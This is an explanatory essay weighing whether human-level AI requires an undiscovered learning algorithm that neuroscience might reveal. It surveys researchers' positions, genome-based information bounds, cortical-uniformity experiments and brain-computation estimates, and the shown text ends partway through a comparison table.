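# Whether human-level AI needs an undiscovered algorithm, and whether neuroscience will reveal it

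## What is claimed to be missing, and by whom?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers say that current methods can never produce human-level AI, however much data and computing power companies use. Human-level AI means AI that can do, and learn to do, the full range of intellectual work that people can. According to these researchers, it requires a learning or reasoning method that nobody knows yet. Some add that the human brain already uses this method, so studying the brain will reveal it. Sceptical researchers call the supposed method the "mystery algorithm" and expect known methods to be enough once engineers scale them up and combine them.

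Whether human-level AI needs an undiscovered algorithm affects how one forecasts it. Forecasters can extend trends in spending, chip production and engineering effort, at least for a few years, but they have no similar trend for predicting when a discovery will happen.

### How a current system is made

Nearly every leading AI system is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that a company trains first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the result to the next layer. Engineers choose the architecture, the plan of the layers and their connections, before training starts. Since 2017 most have chosen the transformer, which lets the network use every earlier word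 of a passage when it predicts the next one. The weights number in the billions and start out random. Training adjusts them, and everything the model learns is stored in them.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model goes through trillions of words of text and predicts each word (or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Suppose a text contains "water freezes at zero degrees" and the model, given the first four words, assigns a probability of 20% to "degrees". The training program calculates the error as minus the natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.6. At 50%, the error would have been 0.7. Backpropagation then works backward through the layers to compute how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the error. The training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process on more text.

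Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write this kind of learning as a search for the best weights:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x_{\text{in}}$ for the text so far, $x_{\text{tar}}$ for the word that actually follows, $f_\theta$ for the model's guess and $\mathcal{L}$ for the error, averaged over the data $\mathcal{D}$. People choose the data and decide what counts as input and what as target. The formula includes no way for the model to select what it reads next. Dupoux and colleagues list this among the method's main limits.

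A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so companies train it further. For the present dispute the important stage is reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards for the results of one's own actions, on tasks whose answers a program can check: a sum with a known result, or a piece of software that either passes its tests or fails them. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training shifts the weights so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely. Dupoux and colleagues give the general aim of such learning, which written out term by term is to maximise

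$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\,\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the model's rule for choosing its next action, $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ for the second and so on, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many attempts. When a model solves a mathematics problem, its actions are the words it writes, and the reward may be a single 1 or 0 at the end. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice tasks of this sort. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* his examples are navigating a web browser and using Excel to write financial models.

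A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can still use new information in its input, an ability known as in-context learning. If someone pastes in the rules of a card game invented that morning, the model will play it, perhaps well. But playing doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts without the rules unless somebody supplies them again. Dupoux and colleagues say that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially *nothing*". This is true of the weights, but the two sides disagree about how far in-context learning can substitute for lasting learning, and therefore about whether the claim is true of the model's behaviour.

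### Three claims in one

Someone who says that an undiscovered algorithm is missing, and that neuroscience will find it, has made three claims:

- Insufficiency: known methods will not reach human-level AI, whatever their scale.
- Single algorithm: the missing thing is one discoverable algorithm, as opposed to a long series of small improvements.
- Neuroscience: the study of the brain is where researchers will find it.

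People often argue for one of these claims and assume the others without argument. Patel accepts insufficiency, at least for the methods of late 2025, but not every claim that is often attached to it. He points out that people do not need a special training phase for every piece of software they might one day use, and that a model that does need one is not close to learning as people do. He thinks models lack continual learning, which is lasting learning that goes on while a system is in use, without loss of earlier skills. Yet he doubts that anyone will solve it all at once. He expects it to develop like in-context learning, which an early language model, GPT-3, showed to be powerful in 2020 and which laboratories have gradually improved since.

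Dupoux and colleagues reject the single algorithm more explicitly. They propose three cooperating parts: one that learns by observing, one that learns by acting, and a controller that decides which data to learn from and when to switch between the other two. Versions of the first two have existed for years, as self-supervised learning (which includes pretraining) and reinforcement learning. They say nobody has a good way to join the parts or a method for building the whole system at scale. They draw mostly on research into how infants and animals learn, which is cognitive science and only partly neuroscience.

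Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, thinks present methods are fundamentally inadequate, but he has reason to reject the claim that neuroscience will reveal what is missing. In a July 2026 lecture, reported in Chinese by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he told researchers to look for the basic principles of intelligence and not to be misled by the details of our own minds. He regards even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as features of one particular world, which an agent should discover for itself. He was criticising the habit of building human knowledge into machines, and the report doesn't mention any criticism of neuroscientists. But evolution shaped the human brain for that same world, so anyone who takes his advice will experiment on artificial agents and has no special reason to map a cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain on which theories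 of human intelligence usually centre.

Even if the brain runs a superb algorithm, human-level AI might not come from neuroscience. Engineers might get there first by a clumsier method, before neuroscientists have fully described the brain's algorithm, or they might discover that algorithm themselves. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI and is firmly convinced that the cortex holds the answer, seems to expect something like the latter. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) locates the bottleneck with researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online. So "the brain has it" and "neuroscience will reveal it" are different predictions, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

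### How new would it have to be?

"New paradigm" is a vague term. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) suggests making it more precise by treating the history of the field as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks of several layers in 1967, modern deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. One can then ask how far back human-level AI will turn out to have branched off from the line that led to today's LLMs. This suggests four grades of novelty.

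| Grade | What changes | What stays | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | The data, settings or timetable of training | The LLM and its learning algorithm | Updating a released model's weights every week instead of every few months |
| Added component | A new part works alongside the LLM | The LLM itself | A lasting memory, or a program that reasons by explicit rules |
| Replacement for the LLM | The architecture and what it learns to predict | Deep learning, including backpropagation | A network that learns from video what an action will lead to |
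| Replacement for deep learning | The learning algorithm | Perhaps only the general idea of a neural network | The learning rule of the cortex, if it proves to be something else |

Alexander thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning as well.

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears at the lower grades. Laboratories make adjustments all the time, so a person who says that "something is missing" and means an adjustment may expect the same developments over the next five years as a person who says that known methods suffice. Byrnes has noticed a similar ambiguity among researchers who focus on LLMs. They readily agree that important changes in algorithms might still come, but answer any other question about the future as though none will. An added component is harder to classify because, if it is itself a known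 method, the result is a hybrid that those who believe in known methods can claim as their own. The dispute has most substance at the two replacement grades.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that one algorithm underlies human intelligence is older than deep learning. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle observed that the cortex looks much the same everywhere, whether a region handles vision, touch or movement, and proposed that all of it performs the same basic operation. Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, built on this proposal in *On Intelligence* (2004). He argued that the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next, and he founded a company, Numenta, to turn the theory into software. He revised the theory in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), arguing that each of the many thousands of small columns in the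 cortex learns its own model of an object, including a map of where its parts lie. The columns then combine their results, which he calls voting, to identify the object.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar claim. In a talk summarised by Futurism, he divided the neocortex (here, the cortex) into roughly 300 million modules that recognise patterns. They organise themselves into hierarchies, with simple patterns at the bottom and complex concepts at the top, and they "all have the same algorithm", though he would not claim that anyone fully understood it. Byrnes counts 100 million repeating units and says that nobody knows how they work. The difference between the two figures suggests that there is little agreement even on what the unit is.

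Both men expected an account of the cortex to make intelligent machines possible. The systems that led the field after about 2012 were instead built by training ever larger networks with backpropagation. People who still held the older hope then criticized those systems for what they still could not do.

### Who says what now

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, now chairs the start-up AMI Labs. He thinks AI is missing a world model, a system that predicts what state of the world would follow from the present state and an imagined action, so that it can plan. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that he called the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He had said at Davos that January that language "is easy", according to Fortune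 (2026). By October he granted that AI proves theorems, but *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports him saying that robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. His laboratory's design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every detail, but it is still a deep neural network, so LeCun wants to replace the LLM and is content to keep deep learning.

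Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, goes further. He says an agent should always be learning from its own actions and their results, and never from a finished set of human data. When he left his previous employer in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asked for "fundamentally new ideas" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). His designs are less radical than this language, which sounds like the most radical of the four grades. *The Oak Architecture* (Sutton, 2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system that still has weights, each with its own learned rate of change. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that ideas behind "continual backprop", a variant of backpropagation, can stop networks from forgetting old skills as they learn new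 ones.

One of Sutton's claims now looks weaker. In June 2026 he argued that generative AI cannot evaluate its own output and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that within three months OpenAI had disclosed an internal model's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Sutton could reply that mathematics, unlike most of life, has an external check on correctness, which would make his claim narrower but better.

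Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), said in a November 2025 interview that models are far worse than people at generalising from examples they have seen to new cases. He also said that the field, after five years of scaling up, was returning to an age of research (recalled in 机器之心's Chinese-language article *Ilya新模型要来了？*, 2026). He expected more data and computing to bring further progress, but hardly another leap like those of the previous decade. SSI had published no research by late August 2026, so it was impossible to tell how far his remedy departs from current practice. A Globes headline, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), at least suggests that he has not given up on language models.

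Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine the pattern-learning of neural networks with symbols, meaning the explicit variables, facts and rules that logicians and programmers use. Alexander therefore places him among those who expect a combination of deep learning and something else. Symbolic programs date back to the 1950s, so on Marcus's view the missing ingredient has largely been discovered already, but how to make it work with neural networks is still unknown.

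Byrnes holds the view closest to the whole three-part claim. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out, that LLMs lack it, and that no amount of extra training or surrounding software will make up for that. He adds that he could be wrong, and that events should show quite soon whether he is.

People who think known methods suffice are harder to quote, because few of them publicly announce that nothing is missing. Byrnes, who disagrees with them, guesses that probably more than 95% of those who work on AI safety, alignment and governance see LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, but he doesn't base this on a survey. Alexander gives one version of the reasoning, which is that LLMs still improve with scale, and laboratories don't need a new paradigm as long as that continues. A reader commenting on Patel's essay describes a possible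 mechanism. With enough varied practice, models might become general-purpose agents that can enter a new situation, take notes and work it out as they go. Where that fails, thousands of copies could collect data, build new training tasks and update the shared weights. Together, the copies might need a thousand times more data than a person to learn a job, but still learn it sooner.

Someone can expect human-level AI very soon and still think it needs a new method, if they expect AI to help discover it. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Neither estimate shows whether a new method has to come first. In *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, a new method does have to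 come first. According to a comment under Patel's essay, continual learning in the scenario improves incrementally until partway through 2027, when researchers whom AI has made much faster find a method that is more principled and more like human learning.

The proponents disagree about what is missing. LeCun and Sutton both want world models but mean different things by the term. LeCun wants systems that learn from video, audio and other recordings how the physical world responds to actions. Sutton told his July audience that world models built as low-level physics simulators were an extremely narrow idea, and that a proper model should be able to answer a question such as "if I take this job, will I be happy?" Marcus wants explicit rules, whereas Sutton has long advised building in as little human knowledge as possible. Sutskever identifies only a problem, which any of the others could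 claim to solve.

This disagreement counts more against the claim that a single algorithm is missing than against the claim that present methods are insufficient. If LeCun, Sutton and Marcus are each right about a necessary ingredient, several things are missing. If only one of them is right, then leading experts have misjudged what intelligence requires, and outsiders have little basis for choosing among them. Their complaints overlap much more than their remedies do. They say that present systems need too much data and stop learning when people start to use them. This overlap is the best evidence these opinions provide that present methods are insufficient. But opinion should not carry much weight here, because nearly everyone has a stake. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion and SSI $7 billion on the premise that something is missing, and LeCun estimates that investment on the opposite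 premise is in the hundreds of billions.

### What counts as human-level

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual label for human-level AI, that "for me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI probably built Astra by the methods described above. If it did, and if Brockman and Huang were right, the insufficiency claim is already false.

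The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, looked for the standard the two men had applied and found that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold. The field has no generally accepted test either, so Astra's high scores on mathematics and puzzle benchmarks could not settle the matter.

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, found veterans just as divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early chatbot is general but weak. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and learn much better, without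 needing to take in the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term AGI, had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, faster but without a creative spark.

Their answers to whether an algorithm is missing depend mostly on their definitions of human-level AI. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, nothing was missing even in 2023. Present methods fail Bach's standard almost automatically, because it specifies how a system should learn and they do not learn that way. A definition of that kind decides the dispute in advance. It seems fairer to judge a system only by its results, however it achieves them, as long as those results include learning new work as well as doing familiar work.

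Several people have proposed tests for human-level AI based on what a system can accomplish. Byrnes asks for an AI that can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. Patel's threshold is fully automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs. In his response to Huang, Marcus pointed to ten very different tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had set out, with success at eight or more counting as strong evidence of generality. A system might well pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that known methods "cannot reach human-level AI" means little unless the person making it specifies the test.

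A definition based on intellectual work seems to leave out housework, which the ten-year-old in LeCun's example can do. Patel answers that people learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little training, which suggests that the hardware is adequate and the shortfall is in learning. If so, the test should include household robots.

Whoever sets the test must also specify whether it applies to a single model or to several working together. A more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it, so the AGI Society declined to credit the discovery to Astra alone. That decision is reasonable if the question is whether one model is an AGI. But if the question is whether known methods suffice, a result from two models is as good as a result from one, provided that people built both with methods they already had.

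## Does the brain prove that a better algorithm exists?

Byrnes's main argument for a missing algorithm is that every person carries a working copy of it. He calls the human brain an existence proof, an example which shows that something is possible before anyone knows how to build it. The argument takes up a few paragraphs of *Foom & Doom 1* and has five premises:

- People can do things that AI cannot, such as found and run a company unaided.
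- The cortex, which Byrnes takes to be the main source of human intelligence, is a nearly uniform learning system that starts life with random connections.
- The design of the whole brain is small enough to fit in the human genome.
- Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet a single brain design went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection with survival on the African savannah.
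- Nobody understands the cortex. A correct and complete theory of it would yield a simulation that could do everything the cortex does, and the existing simulations are toys.

Byrnes concludes that a very different kind of learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. The premises about the genome, the chimpanzee and the uniform cortex, if true, show that the brain's algorithm is compact and general, but not that engineers lack it. To support that claim, Byrnes relies on the things AI cannot do and on the toy simulations.

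The list of things AI cannot do keeps getting shorter. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) wrote in *A critique of pure learning* that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. That is no longer true of language and reasoning. His other examples, such as stalking prey and loading a dishwasher, have held up better, and they resemble LeCun's complaint about household robots. But we can't tell why an AI fails at a task from the failure alone. An AI that cannot run a company might have the wrong learning algorithm, too little practice at long tasks, or no lasting memory.

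### What fits in a genome

Michael Nielsen quantifies the genome premise in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks. DNA is a chain of base pairs, each with four possible values, so recording one takes two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and therefore holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs. Nobody knows how much of that difference affects the brain, so Nielsen assumes half for the sake of argument.

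A list of every connection in the brain would be far longer. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that specifying the wiring of the human cortex alone would take at least $10^{15}$ bits. Picking out one neuron among 10 billion takes 33 bits, so $10^{15}$ bits can name about 3,000 partners for each neuron. This is consistent with estimates of the real number, which run from 1,000 to 10,000.

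| Quantity | Bits | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human genome | 6 billion | 750 megabytes |
| Difference between human and chimpanzee genomes | 250 million | 31 megabytes |
| Half of that difference, assumed to concern the brain | 125 million | 16 megabytes |
| Wiring of the cortex, connection by connection | $10^{15}$ | 125 terabytes |

Nielsen's arithmetic is right, but one of his comparisons is unfair. He allows ten numbers for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 70 quadrillion bits in total, and says the genetic description is about half a billion times smaller. He gets that ratio by dividing by the 125 million bits that distinguish a human brain from a chimpanzee's, which don't describe a whole brain. Dividing by the full genome instead gives a ratio of about 12 million, or about 170,000 with Shuvaev and colleagues' lower count of the bits needed to describe the connections.

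Even the smallest of these ratios supports Nielsen's conclusion. The genome cannot list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. The bound therefore applies only to the innate design, which includes the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring plan and any built-in knowledge. An adult's vocabulary, memories of friends and knowledge of a trade are stored in connections shaped by decades of experience, and those can hold far more than 750 megabytes. The calculation also leaves out whatever the egg cell contributes by affecting how the genome is read, as a commenter on Byrnes's essay objected.

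The bound is also less restrictive than it sounds. Nielsen calculates that 16 megabytes of genetic difference is equivalent to 25 million words of English, or about thirty King James Bibles. A text that long could describe one elegant principle in great detail or thousands of unrelated tricks. He would like there to be a simple algorithm, mostly because optimists get more research done, but he doubts anyone will ever write one in under a thousand lines of code.

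LLMs pass the same test. In a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that a 30-page guide could convey much of the core of a modern LLM. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 90 kilobytes, less than a hundredth of Nielsen's 16 megabytes. The comparison is rough, since the genome must also encode other organs and the guide takes chips and software libraries for granted. Only the recipe for an LLM is short; the hundreds of billions of weights that training produces correspond to the adult brain's connections. Both systems grow from a compact description into something far larger, so compactness cannot be what sets the brain apart from LLMs. Greenblatt adds that even the simple core of an LLM took many years of research to reach.

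### A larger version of an old design

Humans and chimpanzees also diverged only about 5 million years ago, by Nielsen's figure, which left little time for separate machinery to evolve for each human skill. Nielsen nevertheless guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in those 125 million bits. Zador would look further back, to the basic organisation of the neocortex, which was in place about 100 million years ago. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

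Size accounts for much of the rest. Beren Millidge (2022) says in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* that a human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and that it has as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. Primates have an advantage over most mammals because their neurons stay densely packed as brain size increases. According to *Evolution of the human brain*, the primate cortex expanded mainly by adding more columns of cells.

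This supports Byrnes's claim that a compact design can achieve a great deal, but it supports his opponents at least as much, because it means that human intelligence evolved largely by scaling up an existing design. Whether engineers can do the same depends on whether their current design is good enough to be worth scaling, and we can't learn that from the history of primates.

No single brain invented rockets, either. People developed them over many generations, each learning from what earlier ones had said and written, and LLMs learn from the same material. Byrnes replies that people can also start from nothing. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created their own sign language, and he says that an LLM trained without any grammatical text would never produce grammar. The contrast is a good one for LLMs as companies now train them, but it is weaker as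 a claim about known learning methods in general. In a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, artificial agents that shared a simulated world and had never been exposed to human language began to use symbols with interpretable meanings, though their signals were far simpler than a sign language.

### Is the cortex one algorithm?

If every region of the cortex learns in the same way, one discovery might explain vision, speech and planning. In 2015, Jacob Cannell developed a version of this idea that he called the "universal learning machine". The machine starts with a rough initial structure that makes some patterns easier to learn than others, an innate system of rewards, and a general learning algorithm, and it gets everything else from experience. Cannell contrasted this with the view, common in evolutionary psychology, that the mind is a collection of specialised modules that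 evolved separately.

The best-known evidence for a general learner comes from experiments in which Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, the experimenters damaged a midbrain region where many fibres from the eye normally end, and cut the pathway that carries sound signals to the thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. Fibres from the eye then grew into the vacated hearing section of the thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

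The auditory cortex came to resemble visual cortex. It developed groups of neurons that each responded most strongly to edges at a particular angle, and these groups formed a map, though a more disorderly one than in normal visual cortex. In a later experiment, the team trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The animals could still recognize lights when they relied mainly on the rewired pathway, but not after the experimenters destroyed the rewired cortex.

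*Against cortical reorganisation* accepts these results but interprets them more modestly. Noticing a light does not require neurons tuned to angles, so the behaviour shows only that auditory cortex can perform a generic operation, such as detecting a signal, on an unfamiliar input. This is a fair objection to the idea that the region took on a new function, but it hardly counts against uniformity, since regions that run the same algorithm would be expected to treat an unfamiliar input this way. The experiment does not show how much of the cortex's work is generic.

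*Functional and structural changes throughout the auditory system* describes an area that normally helps cats locate sounds. In deaf cats, it helps them locate lights at the edge of vision, which they do better than hearing cats. This advantage disappeared when experimenters temporarily switched the area off. Another area, next to regions that process visual motion, made deaf cats more sensitive to motion. The first area apparently still locates things when its usual sense is absent. The function of these areas therefore seems less flexible than their input, which suggests that the cortex is not completely uniform.

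Anatomists disagree in much the same way. Early counts found 80 to 120 neurons in a cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres wide, in almost every area and species. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, with about 270. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reviews later work that does not support a standard column. In monkeys, for example, the branches of one type of neuron become larger and more complex from the first visual area to those further forward. Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012), in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, examined seven primate species and found that neuron density changes steadily from the front of the cortex to the back. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, point out that neuroscientists derived the supposedly standard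 circuit from the primary visual cortex, which may be the most extreme area. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, however, finds that the many similarities between areas give enormous support to the idea of a repeated circuit.

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he revised in January 2026, Byrnes acknowledges the differences and compares them to the settings an engineer chooses before training a network, such as how fast the weights change or how many layers there are. Some parts of the cortex have three layers and others six, with a fairly continuous series of intermediate forms between them. He argues that a single learning algorithm with adjustable settings can change gradually and stay useful at every step, which a program for sorting lists could not do while turning into a program for solving logic puzzles. The steady gradients that Cahalane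 and colleagues found fit this interpretation quite well.

The late AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought it was a mistake to search for one principle behind intelligence. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote. He argued that intelligence comes from a large and varied society of simple processes, and pointed to the hundreds of brain regions with different architectures and roles. Nielsen answers that such differences can still come from common principles, as the motions of comets and planets both come from gravity. On the present evidence, it seems most likely that the cortex has a shared learning mechanism with important local variations. That is enough for the existence proof, but writing down the shared algorithm may leave much of the work undone, because the variations may be hard to work out.

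Cannell and Byrnes agree that the cortex is uniform but draw opposite conclusions from it. Cannell saw evidence for the universal learning machine hypothesis in the success of deep learning, in which a simple general method learns vision from images and speech from recordings. He expected human-level AI around the time engineers could train networks with about the computing power of a brain. A uniform cortex is as compatible with a known algorithm as with an unknown one.

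### What is there at birth, and what lies outside the cortex

Zador challenges the existence proof on different grounds, arguing that most animal behaviour owes little to clever learning because it is present at birth. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Evolution favours such head starts because an animal that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth will usually outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up.

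All this knowledge has to pass through what Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, the compression of a brain's wiring into a much smaller genome. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether such compression can preserve skills. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and a second network with about 2,000 weights to act as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers used these outputs as the large network's starting weights, trained it a little more, recompressed it and repeated the cycle. After these cycles, a large network built entirely from the small one recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a network fully trained from a random start.

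On a harder task with colour photographs, networks whose weights had passed through the bottleneck started at 76% accuracy instead of 10%, but then learned no faster than ordinary ones. On pictures of clothing, a network that had inherited its weights from the digit task learned slightly more slowly than one that had inherited none. Networks that inherited only the first layers from the photograph task did show some transfer when learning house numbers. The experiment shows that a small genome can supply skills, but it provides little support for the hope that the same compression also makes a system learn much faster.

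If evolution did much of the learning, then the brain's training includes more than a person's few decades of experience, and its algorithm need not be so remarkable. This argument is strongest for walking, seeing and recognising faces, and weak for founding companies or doing calculus, which evolution did not select for.

Byrnes accepts that much is innate but places most of it outside the cortex. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* he proposes that more than 90% of the brain by volume starts out useless and has to learn, including the cortex, the striatum (which helps to select actions) and the cerebellum. The brainstem and hypothalamus come ready-made. They control the behaviour of newborns and provide signals that guide what the rest of the brain learns. In mice, for instance, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes the mouse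 run. Adam Marblestone, who supports this division, cites suggestive evidence in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put detailed, species-specific instructions there and left the cortex comparatively generic.

The division is probably too clean. Zador mentions a region of the cortex that specialises in faces, and monkeys that had never seen a face preferred faces when they first saw them. He thinks the circuitry is innate and the particular faces are learned. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023), in *How deep is the brain?*, object to theories that treat the cortex as a self-contained hierarchy, because every cortical area exchanges signals directly with regions beneath the cortex. Byrnes allows for some of this in a footnote, saying that the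 cortex works with the thalamus, the basal ganglia (the striatum and its neighbours) and other structures.

A reader of his essay who has built models of the basal ganglia took the point much further. This reader thinks the cortex does roughly the same type of thing as a transformer, building a large predictive model of the world, and that LLMs lack an equivalent of the brain regions beneath the cortex. Human-level AI would then be an LLM with extra parts. In terms of the four grades of novelty, the brain would be evidence for an added component rather than a new learning algorithm, and the existence proof doesn't rule this out.

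### Would anyone recognise the algorithm?

Byrnes infers that the cortex's algorithm is unknown from the fact that no one has a working simulation. But engineers might already be using the algorithm, or a close relative, without anyone having recognised it in the cortex. Another commenter on his essay made this objection and cited Millidge's view that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

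Artificial networks do resemble the brain in some ways. Quanta Magazine (2022) reports that Martin Schrimpf, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared how well 43 artificial networks predicted recordings of human brain activity, and that transformers did best. The University of Oxford describes a model by Kevin Nejad, Rui Ponte Costa and colleagues in which the layers of the cortex learn by predicting their own inputs, much as an LLM does in pretraining. Neither result identifies the brain's learning algorithm. Quite different algorithms can produce similar internal patterns when they learn from similar data, as Cannell noted for the features that visual cortex develops. A transformer could therefore predict brain activity well and still have learned differently.

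Individual neurons also differ from artificial ones. The historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the early mathematical model of the neuron that led to artificial networks is "complete rubbish" as biology. Millidge does not think this makes much difference to capacity, because even five extra adjustable properties per real neuron would be few compared with its thousand or more synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals.

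Millidge also compares the number of connections in the brain and in artificial networks. Counting each synapse as one weight, he estimates that the language areas of the cortex have 400 to 700 billion weights. (His inputs, 6% of 16 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, give nearly a trillion, but he claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten or a hundred.) The largest language models of 2022 had about the same number and, in his judgment, roughly comparable ability. An artificial network with about 1.2 billion weights transcribed speech almost as well as people, whose auditory cortex has perhaps a trillion synapses but does much more than transcription. These figures are crude, but they give no sign that the brain does more with each connection than artificial networks do.

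Millidge is less confident about the learning rule. He says the brain probably does not use backpropagation, because each synapse has access only to local signals, whereas backpropagation needs information from the whole network. Since backpropagation is very efficient, the brain's substitute could well be worse. But evolution has had a long time to improve it, and Millidge suspects that better rules exist. He thinks the brain's most likely advantage is in how much it learns from limited data, which is a separate comparison from the number of weights.

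The commenter who cited Millidge also pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well without clearly surpassing it. The commenter suggested that they may all have run into the same limit, and that most of the remaining gains will come from scale. Someone replied that the limit might belong to the whole approach. This is a good reply, because all of these designs learn by backpropagation from much the same data. Their similar results suggest that another architecture of that kind won't change much, but they don't test a different learning algorithm. Byrnes can also point to a 2020 comparison as evidence that changes in method have mattered before. In it, transformers and the networks they replaced improved along separate curves as computing power increased.

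### How much computation a brain uses

A brain does most of its computing when electrical pulses, known as spikes, cross synapses. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that this happens $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ times a second. He treats $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations a second as a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI would need. A billion seconds is nearly 32 years, so the computation that takes someone from birth to full adult competence is at most about

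$$10^{14}\ \text{operations per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{23}\ \text{operations.}$$

Others would allow more operations. Joe Carlsmith, in a long report on the brain's computation, allowed up to 100 for each spike that crosses a synapse. For comparison, OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, probably mostly in 2022.

| Assumed rate of the brain (operations per second) | Total over a billion seconds | Lifetimes in GPT-4's training |
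|---|---|---|
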